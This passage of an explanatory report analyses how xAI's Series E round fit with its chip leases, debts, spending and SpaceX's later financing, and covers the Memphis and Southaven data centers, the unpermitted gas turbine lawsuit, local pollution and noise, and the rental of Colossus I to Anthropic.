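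Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the suits on 13 April 2026 without deciding whether Musk had harmed Tesla. She ruled that they belonged in Texas because Tesla's shareholders had voted to require derivative suits to be filed there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reported that the investors appealed a month later.

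A new suit over Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI would face a higher barrier. Texas lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before bringing derivative suits, and Tesla requires 3% of its stock. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders rejected proposals to limit its use of such laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* (2025). A 3% stake was worth more than $26 billion at June 2025 prices. Few shareholders own that much, and those who do are mostly large fund managers that seldom sue the companies they invest in. The lack of a successful lawsuit would therefore be poor evidence that the deal was fair.

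### How Tesla defends the deal

Tesla's main defense, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026), is that it invested on "market terms consistent with those previously agreed to by other investors". The share count confirms that the price, at least, was consistent with theirs. Outside investors had paid billions of dollars at that price before Tesla signed, which was not the case in the merger of xAI and X.

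The price that outside investors paid is good evidence that Musk did not make Tesla pay more than anyone else. It is weaker evidence that xAI was worth that much, because several of the largest buyers also did business with xAI. It also does not show whether Tesla, which makes cars and robots, should have invested in xAI.

Tesla also points to its review process, which requires the board's audit committee to approve any deal above $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. The committee considers how large that interest is and whether an unrelated company could have expected similar terms. In April 2026 its members were Robyn Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch. Three other Tesla directors, Musk, his brother Kimbal and Ira Ehrenpreis, were not on the committee. Ehrenpreis also sits on SpaceX's board and had SpaceX stock worth about $145 million at the merger price.

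Tesla disclosed that committee members Gebbia, Hartung and Murdoch, or funds connected to them, had invested in companies that had ties to other Tesla directors or did business with Tesla. It did not name the companies, so shareholders cannot tell whether any of the three owned stock in xAI or SpaceX. The board concluded that none of the investments was large enough to affect the directors' independence.

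One precedent favors Tesla. In 2016 it bought SolarCity, a solar panel company that Musk chaired, for $2.6 billion, and shareholders accused him of using Tesla to rescue his own investment. After years of litigation, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Tesla had paid a fair price, according to Teslarati. But SolarCity was publicly traded, so the courts could compare what Tesla paid with a market price. A court reviewing the xAI purchase would have only the Series E price and any valuation work Tesla's directors had done.

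The $2 billion investment was also small for Tesla. It was less than 5% of the $44.1 billion Tesla had in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, so even a total loss would not have threatened the company. Shareholders would still have borne the loss, and many of them could have bought SpaceX shares themselves a few months later if they had wanted a stake in xAI.

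## How did the round fit with xAI's debts, chip leases and spending?

The Series E paid for only part of what xAI was building. Around the same time, separate companies managed by Valor raised money to buy chips and leased them to xAI under three contracts that require payments of $20.2 billion. xAI and X also owed billions on older loans. $20 billion would have lasted about 17 months at the rate the two businesses spent money in 2025, or about seven months at the rate of early 2026.

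### Two sums of about $20 billion

The $20 billion chip plan that Valor was arranging, reported in October 2025, was separate from the Series E. According to investingLive (2025), the plan was expected to draw about $7.5 billion from investors and up to $12.5 billion from lenders. Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B* relayed a Wall Street Journal report on an earlier, smaller version, in which Valor was helping xAI arrange up to $12 billion of debt for the same purpose.

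| | Series E | Valor chip financing, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the money | xAI | A separate company set up by Valor |
| Equity | $20 billion, or very nearly | $7.5 billion |
| Debt | Little or none | Up to $12.5 billion |
| What investors get | Shares in xAI | A stake in a company that owns chips, or its debt |
| What xAI gets | Cash | The use of chips for five years |
| What xAI owes | No repayment | Rent |

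The two deals are easy to confuse because Valor and Nvidia took part in both. Treating them as one leaves out billions of dollars that investors and lenders put into xAI's chips, and makes the Series E look like mostly borrowed money.

xAI turned to Valor because it could not fully fund its plans, according to *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI and Anthropic relied heavily on cloud companies for computing power, while xAI wanted to own most of its data centers. A company that rents from a cloud provider pays as it goes. One that builds its own data centers needs most of the money at the start.

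### How a Valor chip lease works

Valor did not raise the $20 billion in one go. It set up a fund, Valor Compute Infrastructure, which finances chips in batches through special-purpose vehicles. The best-documented vehicle bought $5.4 billion of equipment. The investment firm Apollo, which led the lending, describes the terms in Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. The deal works as follows:

1. Valor and Apollo create a new company to own one batch of chips.
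2. Investors led by Valor put $1.9 billion into the vehicle. Lenders led by Apollo lend it $3.5 billion until February 2031, at 7.375% interest.
3. The vehicle buys the equipment, which includes Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*.
4. xAI uses the chips and pays rent for five years. The lease is "triple-net", which means that the tenant also pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance.
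5. The vehicle pays its lenders out of the rent. What remains belongs to the investors.
6. At the end xAI can buy the chips, if the contract follows the plan that The Information reported in October.

According to Apollo, the vehicle buys the chips directly from the manufacturer, so xAI never has to put up the purchase price. Press reports often said that the vehicle would lease the chips "back" to xAI, which suggests a sale-leaseback, where xAI would buy the chips, sell them to the vehicle for cash and then rent them. Accountants may still treat a deal like Apollo's as a sale-leaseback if the lessee controlled the equipment first, for example because it had placed the order.

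The investors' $1.9 billion protects the lenders. If xAI stopped paying at the start and the vehicle could sell its chips for only 65% of what they cost, the lenders would get their $3.5 billion back and the investors would lose everything. Rent payments can reduce the loan over time, but the chips also lose value, so the lenders stay safe only if the loan shrinks at least as fast as the chips' resale price.

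Under the original plan, lenders would recover their money from the hardware instead of depending on xAI's credit, according to investingLive. That changed when SpaceX bought xAI and guaranteed the lease, which means SpaceX must pay if xAI does not. Apollo says the guarantee supports the notes' investment-grade rating, which means a rating agency considers default fairly unlikely. The lenders therefore rely on SpaceX's credit, with the chips as a second source of repayment.

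The Series E probably also helped xAI get the $3.5 billion from Apollo's group, because the group provided it in February 2026, just after xAI had collected $19.4 billion from shareholders.

### Why the accounts treat the leases as debt

Quartz described the October plan as a way for xAI to gain computing power without adding traditional corporate debt, because the vehicle would borrow the money. That is legally correct, but xAI still has to pay the rent that repays the vehicle's lenders.

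SpaceX puts the total payments under the three Valor leases at $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million. These add up to $20.2 billion, which differs from the other sums of about $20 billion because it is the amount xAI has to pay over the life of the leases. It includes the financiers' return and is more than the chips cost.

The $5.4 billion purchase very probably belongs to one of the three leases, each of which requires payments 22% to 29% above that amount. If the same markup applies to all three, the vehicles bought about $16 billion of equipment, somewhat less than the $20 billion originally planned.

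If each lease runs for five years, the payments average $4.0 billion a year, more than the AI segment's entire revenue in 2025.

Accountants classify a lease by its terms, whatever it is called. Someone who agrees to pay for a car over most of its useful life, cannot cancel, and can keep it at the end has more or less bought it on credit. The Valor leases are closer to that than to a weekend car rental. When a company sells equipment and leases it back on such terms, accountants do not treat the deal as a sale. The company keeps the equipment on its books as an asset and records the financier's money as a loan. Each rent payment counts partly as interest and partly as repayment.

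The totals in SpaceX's accounts are consistent with this treatment. On 31 March 2026 the company reported minimum lease payments of $5.8 billion, far less than the Valor contracts alone require. It also reported $29.1 billion of debt, including a $20 billion bank loan. Chip financing probably makes up much of the remaining $9.1 billion. The Valor share would grow as more equipment arrived.

The combined debts of SpaceX, xAI and X rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, according to The Information's *SpaceX debt grew from $14B in 2024 to $23B in 2025*, which linked the increase to a $4.5 billion lease deal with Valor. The $4.5 billion is lower than any of the three lease totals, probably because it leaves out future interest and equipment that had not yet arrived.

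SpaceX had not drawn on its own credit line at the end of 2025, so most of the $23 billion of debt probably belonged to xAI and X. That debt ranked ahead of the roughly $40 billion of liquidation preferences on xAI's preferred stock. A buyer would therefore have had to pay up to $63 billion for the business before Series E investors were sure of getting all their money back. That was only about a quarter of the valuation they had accepted.

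### The $5 billion borrowed in June 2025

xAI had also borrowed $5 billion in June 2025, before either of the $20 billion deals. It sold notes that paid 12.5% interest and took out two loans, one at a fixed rate and one at a floating rate. Most of the $5 billion cost 12.5% a year. At that rate, interest on the full amount would be $625 million a year, about a fifth of the AI segment's revenue.

The notes were secured, so their holders had a claim on particular assets if xAI defaulted. Lenders who demand 12.5% interest even with that security see a serious risk of not getting paid. Eight months later, the Valor vehicle paid 7.375% with a guarantee from SpaceX.

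SpaceX paid off this debt in March 2026, a month after the merger, with a $20 billion bridge loan rather than money from the Series E. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that covers a company until it arranges longer-term funding. SpaceX used it to repay xAI's notes and both of xAI's loans, along with two loans that X owed. SpaceX spent $14.7 billion more on repaying debts that quarter than a year before, including the cost of paying early, so most of the bridge loan went to replacing old debt, not to buying new chips.

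The new loan was far cheaper. SpaceX pays SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight lending, plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on its credit rating. If SOFR were 4%, the loan's rate would be at most 5.75%, and annual interest on $5 billion would fall from $625 million to $288 million or less. The banks also did not ask for collateral. They were lending to a company with profits from Starlink, while xAI's earlier lenders had depended on a business that lost money.

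SpaceX recorded $1.9 billion of "other" expenses in the quarter, which it attributed mainly to the early repayment and to a fall in the value of its digital assets. It did not give separate figures for the two in its explanation.

The bridge loan runs until September 2027, and SpaceX can extend it to March 2028. If SpaceX lists on the stock market, it must use the proceeds to repay the loan within six months of receiving them. Money from new shareholders would then replace what xAI and X had borrowed.

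### What the AI segment earned and spent

The AI segment lost $6.4 billion from operations, before interest and taxes, in 2025. That was four times as much as the year before.

| Millions | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,620 | $3,201 | $818 |
| Cost of revenue | $1,687 | $2,178 | $456 |
| Research and development | $1,176 | $5,064 | $2,379 |
| Sales, general and administrative costs | $1,105 | $1,827 | $463 |
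| Restructuring | $213 | $487 | –$11 |
| Operating loss | $1,561 | $6,355 | $2,469 |

Costs rose by $5.4 billion in 2025, about nine times as much as revenue, which rose by $0.6 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the increase in costs was in research and development, which includes training Grok. Most of the research and development increase came from computing, with GPU depreciation adding $1.7 billion and cloud computing and other infrastructure adding $1.4 billion. Pay and overheads added $0.8 billion.

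Some of the loss came from outside Grok. The restructuring costs were mostly for settlements with employees laid off after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Legal expenses also rose by $189 million.

The operating loss leaves out most of the money spent on new equipment, because a company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it, as depreciation. The segment's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in 2025, and only a small part of it can have been included in that year's operating loss. The rest will reduce profits in later years.

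This delay is already visible in the segment's results for the first quarter of 2026. Depreciation and similar charges were $1.5 billion, almost twice as much as a year earlier, and capital expenditure of $7.7 billion will push depreciation up further.

### How long would $20 billion last?

A rough estimate of the total cash outflow is the operating loss, minus depreciation and share-based pay, plus capital expenditure. Depreciation uses no cash at the time because the company has already paid for the equipment, and share-based pay uses none because employees receive stock.

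| Billions | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $6.4 | $2.5 |
| Depreciation and amortization | –$3.6 | –$1.5 |
| Share-based pay | –$1.1 | –$0.4 |
| Operating loss in cash | $1.7 | $0.6 |
| Capital expenditure | $12.7 | $7.7 |
| Total outflow | $14.4 | $8.3 |
| Time that $20 billion would last | about 17 months | about 7 months |

Almost all of the outflow was capital expenditure. At the rate of early 2026, spending on buildings and equipment alone would have used up the $20 billion in about eight months. xAI had some control over how long the money lasted, because a company can postpone chip orders more easily than it can stop paying its staff. But postponing orders would have slowed the rapid growth that investors had paid for.

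The estimate leaves out interest. SpaceX, xAI and X together had interest expenses of $1.9 billion in 2025. If all of that belonged to the AI segment, the annual outflow would be $16.3 billion and the money would last less than 15 months. Repaying loans and the financed part of the Valor leases would shorten that further.

Borrowing has a larger effect in the opposite direction. The AI segment raised $16.1 billion more from debt and similar financing in 2025 than in 2024, and repaid $6.8 billion more. The difference of $9.3 billion covered a large part of the year's spending. If lenders had kept covering $9.3 billion a year, xAI would have needed only $5.1 billion a year from its shareholders. The Series E would then have lasted almost four years, although the interest would have grown every year.

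Several smaller items would also have made the money last longer. xAI had some cash before the round, and Tesla's $2 billion came on top of the $20 billion. SpaceX received $1.2 billion more in product rebates in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It counts these rebates with its investment spending, so they probably reduced the cost of equipment.

Press reports gave somewhat lower figures for xAI's cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income, than the $1.2 billion a month that its 2025 accounts imply. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI was burning about $1 billion a month. In January 2026 it reported that xAI had used $7.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or almost $0.9 billion a month. At the rates Bloomberg reported, $20 billion would last 20 to 23 months.

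The accounts probably differ because they cover the last three months of 2025, when xAI was still expanding quickly, and include X for the whole year. They may also count chips that lenders had paid for, which a report on cash burn might leave out. On any of the three figures, xAI would probably have needed more money by late 2027 unless it borrowed heavily, cut its spending or found a large new source of income.

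SpaceX found income by selling computing power. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, in addition to Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month. Google's payments would total about $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Together the two customers would pay $26 billion a year, far more than the AI segment's total outflow in 2025.

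That income is not guaranteed, because either side can end the Google contract with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, and the Anthropic contract has a similar clause. Constellation Research compared SpaceX to a media company that licenses its programs to Netflix because it cannot earn enough from them itself. The comparison is a little unfair, since SpaceX is renting out chips, not Grok. But SpaceX would have had less reason to rent so many chips to its rivals if it had needed them all for its own products.

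The effect on revenue was still large. The segment, which SpaceX had renamed Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). This was more than twice its revenue for all of 2025. By then the segment also included the coding tool Cursor, so not all of the growth came from the businesses that Series E investors had bought into. An estimate based on 2025 shows xAI's position when it sold the shares but is a poor guide to SpaceX's finances a year later.

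### SpaceX's $40 billion chip financing

SpaceX used the extra income to support much larger commitments. On 24 October 2026 it signed a binding commitment letter for a GPU lease of about $40 billion, but it did not expect to complete the main lease until later in the year, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). The next day Musk prematurely wrote on X that the company had "closed $40B of debt for GPUs", according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026).

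The deal resembles the Valor leases. A company managed by Apollo borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX for about five years. The reported figures changed as the deal progressed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | SpaceX signs the commitment letter | about $40 billion of principal |
| 20 November | Apollo and Goldman Sachs price the notes | about $44 billion |
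| 1 December | SpaceX signs the lease | up to $51.3 billion of equipment |

These are three stages of one deal, though EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) compared the last two as if they were separate. Under the signed lease, SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before the Apollo company buys it, or $7.7 billion if SpaceX takes all the equipment. The remaining $43.6 billion is almost exactly what the notes raised. Adding up the three figures would give $135 billion, more than two and a half times the $51.3 billion maximum.

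The notes will pay for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, due in the first half of 2027, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). Investors wanted to buy more notes than were on offer, so the banks increased the amount.

SpaceX still had to accept stricter terms than it had described in October. The signed lease requires it to pay 15% in advance, whereas the commitment letter required no advance payment. SpaceX must also repay each batch slightly faster, in 19 quarterly installments instead of 20. The advance payment protects the lenders in the same way as the investors' $1.9 billion in the Valor vehicle, except that this time the money comes from the tenant. In both cases, the chips can lose some value before the lenders lose money.

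The lease carries an average interest rate of about 8.28%, well below the 12.5% xAI paid in June 2025 but above the 7.375% on the Valor vehicle's notes. The comparison with Valor is inexact because the new rate also covers subordinated notes, whose holders get paid after the other lenders and so demand more interest.

Second Order by TKN estimates that SpaceX will owe about $3.2 billion a quarter once all the equipment is running. That consists of $2.3 billion in repayments and, in the first year, about $0.9 billion in interest. Total interest comes to between $8 billion and $9 billion. The AI segment's revenue for all of 2025 was $3.2 billion. SpaceX can buy each batch of chips for a nominal sum at the end of its lease, so it is in effect buying them in installments.

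The advance payment alone equals more than a third of the Series E. SpaceX's other spending has grown as quickly. The company faced up to $40 billion of additional capital spending in the last quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. At $40 billion, the Series E would cover less than seven weeks of that spending.

xAI could hardly have borrowed on this scale by itself. Musk credited SpaceX's investment-grade rating and its revenue from Starlink and rocket launches. The accounts support at least the part about Starlink. The segment that contains it made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the rocket business lost $0.7 billion. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, placed SpaceX between mature companies such as Google and Meta and startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

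Musk also warned that debt markets had shut out most AI companies (Sinkewicz, 2026, *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs*). He had an interest in making SpaceX's access to money look rare, and at least one smaller company, CoreWeave, could still borrow. In early December it arranged a $4.3 billion loan backed by GPUs, at three percentage points above the overnight benchmark.

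## What did the Memphis data center plan build, and at what local cost?

xAI built two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and a gas-fired power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it ran dozens of turbines without air permits. At the end of 2025 the data centers probably had a little over half of the one million H100 equivalents that xAI claimed. They passed a million by June 2026, but by then SpaceX had agreed to rent all of Colossus I to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors.

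### Where the data centers are

Colossus I is in a former factory in Memphis. xAI had a first cluster of about 100,000 H100s running there in September 2024, after 122 days of work. SpaceX contrasts this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison slightly overstates xAI's speed advantage, because the benchmark is for building on empty land and xAI started with the shell of a factory. A year later the site had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, and used about 300 megawatts, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025).

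Colossus II is also in Memphis, in the Whitehaven neighborhood just north of the border. SpaceX says xAI started a first cluster of 110,000 GB200s there in 91 days and a second of 110,000 GB300s in 64 days. The research organization Epoch AI dates this growth using satellite images and company disclosures. According to its *Colossus 2*, the first cluster was running by 19 October 2025 and the second by 6 April 2026, and another 220,000 GB300s had followed by mid-June.

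The electricity for Colossus II comes from Southaven, Mississippi. According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers' energy use, xAI bought the site of a former Duke Energy power plant there and sends the power north over its own lines. The turbines release their exhaust in Mississippi, although most of the computing happens in Tennessee. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put the turbines there to get faster approval.

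A third data center, which xAI calls MACROHARDRR, is in Southaven, in a former warehouse of about 810,000 square feet on Stateline Road. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Musk had since announced two more. He expected the first, Gun Range, to start operating by the end of November 2026, and the second, Spam, in December. Spam is named after the meat factory it will eventually replace. Plans for Southaven include six data centers in all.

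Epoch AI estimates that Colossus II had cost $9.1 billion by mid-January 2026, a week after xAI announced the Series E, and $35.8 billion by mid-June. The $26.7 billion increase is a third more than the round raised, although outside financiers paid for some of the chips and leased them to xAI.

### Did xAI have a million H100 equivalents?

Independent estimates suggest that xAI had about 554,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, when it claimed over one million.

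Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI counts the 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster at Colossus II as 278,000 H100 equivalents, so each GB200 equals 2.53 H100s, or about 5,000 trillion operations a second.

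| Chips at the end of 2025 | Number | H100s per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s at Colossus I | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| GB200s at Colossus I | 30,000 | 2.53 | 76,000 |
| GB200s at Colossus II | 110,000 | 2.53 | 278,000 |
| Total | 340,000 | | 554,000 |

An H200 counts as one H100 because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, although the H200 has more memory. The total assumes that xAI added few chips to Colossus I after September 2025, which seems reasonable because the site still had only a little over 220,000 GPUs in May 2026.

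The claim falls short regardless of exactly when xAI started each cluster. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus II was the same on 13 January as in October. Even if the second cluster had been running by New Year, the total would have been about 832,000. On Epoch AI's figures, the two sites passed a million between early April and mid-June 2026, when Colossus II alone reached 1,112,000.

A more generous conversion counts each GB200 as five H100s, because the GB200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as with 8-bit ones, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode. This raises xAI's total at the end of 2025 to the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s, and part of the second cluster would have taken it past a million. But 4-bit arithmetic is better suited to running a finished model than to training one, so this method would overstate xAI's capacity to train Grok.

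xAI may also have counted chips that it had installed but not yet started. SpaceX reports that the two sites had 1.0 gigawatt of chips on 31 March 2026, using a measure that ignores whether the chips are running. The two clusters it describes at Colossus II come to 430 megawatts, and Colossus I used about 300. Chips waiting to start could explain the remaining 270 megawatts.

Musk made a similar claim in January, when he announced that Colossus II had reached one gigawatt. Satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling there, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which relayed Epoch AI's findings. Chips overheat without cooling, so the site could not have been running at close to a gigawatt. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus II at about 946 megawatts, making it the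 second-largest AI data center in the world, after the one in New Carlisle that Amazon runs with Anthropic.

xAI's description of its sites as "the world's largest AI supercomputers" depends on the definition. New Carlisle already had 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, slightly more than either Colossus site had at the end of that year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still called Colossus I the largest fully operational cluster in September, but they meant chips that work together as one machine, and they left out Google. That definition matters for training a single large model. For total computing power, xAI was behind.

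xAI built very quickly and eventually reached a million, but probably about five months later than the end-of-2025 date it gave.

### Gas turbines and batteries

The local grid could not deliver enough power on xAI's schedule. In May 2025, Colossus I was drawing 150 megawatts from the Memphis utility and xAI had requested another 150, according to Cleanview. SpaceX says xAI started both sites almost entirely on power it generated itself.

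Most of that power comes from gas turbines, which burn natural gas and use the hot gases to spin a generator. Some models sit on trailers, so a company can have them running within months. Gaffney reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the Southaven plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts by July 2026, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. That is nearly twice the power Epoch AI estimates the chips at Colossus II use. Cooling uses some of the difference, and a data center that cannot rely on the grid needs spare turbines in case others fail.

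SpaceX disclosed two large turbine purchases before its stock market listing. In March 2026 it agreed to buy $805 million of turbines through 2029. On 30 April it agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. The two purchases total about 14% of the amount raised in the Series E. Gizmodo reported the first purchase as $925 million, probably because it counted every turbine agreement SpaceX signed in the first quarter.

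Musk also bought APR Energy, which owns trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines that can generate more than a gigawatt. *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* (Morales, 2026) reports an estimated price of $1 billion. Nobody announced the deal, which became public only through a Federal Trade Commission document. The deal may overlap with the $2 billion purchase, so adding the two could count the same turbines twice.

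SpaceX expects a permanent gas plant to become the main source of power for Colossus II, with more electricity from the grid over time.

Tesla's Megapack batteries smooth the power supply. When thousands of chips start or pause together during training, demand changes faster than a turbine can respond, and batteries can cover the difference. SpaceX, including xAI, bought $191 million of Megapacks in 2024 and $506 million in 2025. It bought another $269 million in April 2026, according to Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks*.

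xAI had installed 168 Megapacks in Memphis and planned to expand to about one gigawatt-hour of storage. That would run the chips at Colossus II for roughly an hour, so the batteries cannot replace the turbines. As Electrek pointed out, most of the electricity they store comes from burning gas anyway.

### Did the turbines need permits?

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it could run its turbines without air permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Between August and December xAI installed 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

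The NAACP, the largest civil rights group in the United States, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. The NAACP (2026) argued that xAI had built a power plant, and that the federal Clean Air Act requires major new sources of pollution to have a permit and the best available pollution controls. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, said the US Environmental Protection Agency had also ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits. It published thermal drone footage of xAI's turbines running nearly two weeks after that ruling.

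xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued. SpaceX agreed to the $2 billion purchase 16 days after the lawsuit was filed. Gizmodo reported that the company added 19 turbines between late March and early May. In July, the regulator's emails showed 59 turbines, about twice as many as xAI had acknowledged (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By the end of that month there were 69.

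In May the NAACP asked the court to order xAI to stop running the turbines until it had permits, according to the Mississippi Free Press. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off Colossus II's power would threaten national security. A Pentagon official testified in writing that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The court refused the department's request on 19 October.

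The national security argument was weaker than it sounded. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor also use Colossus II, so some of the power from Southaven serves other companies. SpaceX had also just rented out Colossus I, and could have ended that rental with 90 days' notice if the military had needed more computing power for Grok.

xAI's own defense did not fare better. It argued that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources", that it had relied on the regulator's advice, and that the law unconstitutionally lets private groups enforce the Clean Air Act. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but she ruled that the court did not have to follow it and that the turbines were not mobile sources.

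Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) noted that the judge did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. But her ruling removes xAI's main argument that it needed no permit. The regulator's advice may still help xAI when the court considers a penalty, since a company looks less reckless if it asked first and received a clear answer.

The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A year of operation would cost xAI up to $45 million in penalties if the court treated the whole plant as one violation, or up to $1.2 billion if it counted the first 27 turbines separately.

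Even $1.2 billion might be less than xAI gained by starting early. According to Gaffney, Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year. xAI earned far less than that from its own products, but the Anthropic agreement shows that the capacity could sell for that much.

On 31 July, Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* that SpaceX had agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines. The company said the work would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*). Some may therefore run much longer than the 12 months that were supposed to make them temporary.

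Removing the unpermitted turbines will not end gas burning at the site, because xAI is also installing permitted ones. Mississippi approved a plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP and two local groups, Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition, appealed the permit, according to People of Color in Tech's *NAACP Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported that xAI's permits allowed a 25% higher limit for pollutants, which had raised concerns about carbon monoxide.

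### Pollution and noise

The NAACP says the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases are a main cause of smog, which irritates the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* later reported alleged emissions of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

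The growth in the plant's capacity from 495 to about 1,775 megawatts can explain the increase. A plant of that size could emit about 6,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at the rate the NAACP alleged for the first turbines.

These numbers are allegations, and the 1,700 tons is an estimate of what the turbines could emit, not a measurement of what they emitted. Actual emissions depend on how many hours each turbine runs and what pollution controls it has. How much pollution nearby residents breathe also depends on the wind and the height of the exhaust stacks, so even a correct total for the plant would not be enough to determine it. Readings from the stacks and the surrounding neighborhoods would be much better evidence.

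The location adds to the anger. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black, according to Stanciuc. The NAACP's complaint is partly that a community with little say in the project has to live with its exhaust. Residents on the Tennessee side have especially little influence because Mississippi's regulator decides what the plant may emit.

Noise is easier for residents to demonstrate. Gaffney described a constant drone in Colonial Hills, a neighborhood near the plant, and said a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce it. Taylor Logsdon, who bought her house there for $79,000 about 11 years ago, said that the noise keeps her children awake and that she doesn't think the family could afford to move.

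Residents have also sued xAI and SpaceX over noise from the data center's power plant, and they want to bring the case on behalf of the wider community. They say the plant has lowered their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they said rested on "flawed legal theories", Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reported.

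### Jobs and taxes

Supporters of the project point mainly to its size. The Law Reporters' *NAACP Sues Musk's xAI, Alleging Illegal Operation of Gas Turbines in Mississippi* (2026) says xAI has invested more than $20 billion in the Southaven data center, but that figure probably reflects planned spending more than money already spent. From the start of 2023 through March 2026, SpaceX's AI segment spent $26.5 billion on buildings and equipment across all locations, and much of that went to the two sites in Tennessee.

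The Southaven development should create few jobs for such a large investment. Harress reported an expected 100, or one for every $200 million. Construction employs more people while it lasts, but most of the money spent on an AI data center goes to chips made elsewhere.

A project with so few permanent jobs benefits its neighbors mostly through taxes. Mississippi's data centers receive large tax incentives, some lasting decades, and officials have kept the details of some deals from the public. Without those details, residents cannot work out how much Southaven will gain or whether that gain covers the cost to them. Harress asked the company, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator to confirm plans for the Spam data center, but none provided answers.

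SpaceX also says that it protects other electricity customers. It has pledged to pay for any new power lines and equipment that its data centers need, and to use less grid power when the community needs it. Because it generates its own electricity, its data centers also compete less with households for power from the grid. That eases pressure on electricity prices for customers across the region, but people in Colonial Hills have to live with the noise and exhaust.

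### Why did SpaceX rent Colossus I to Anthropic?

On 3 May 2026, three months after buying xAI, SpaceX signed an agreement to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. The deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus I within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic urgently needed chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Anthropic had been limiting how much customers could use its models.

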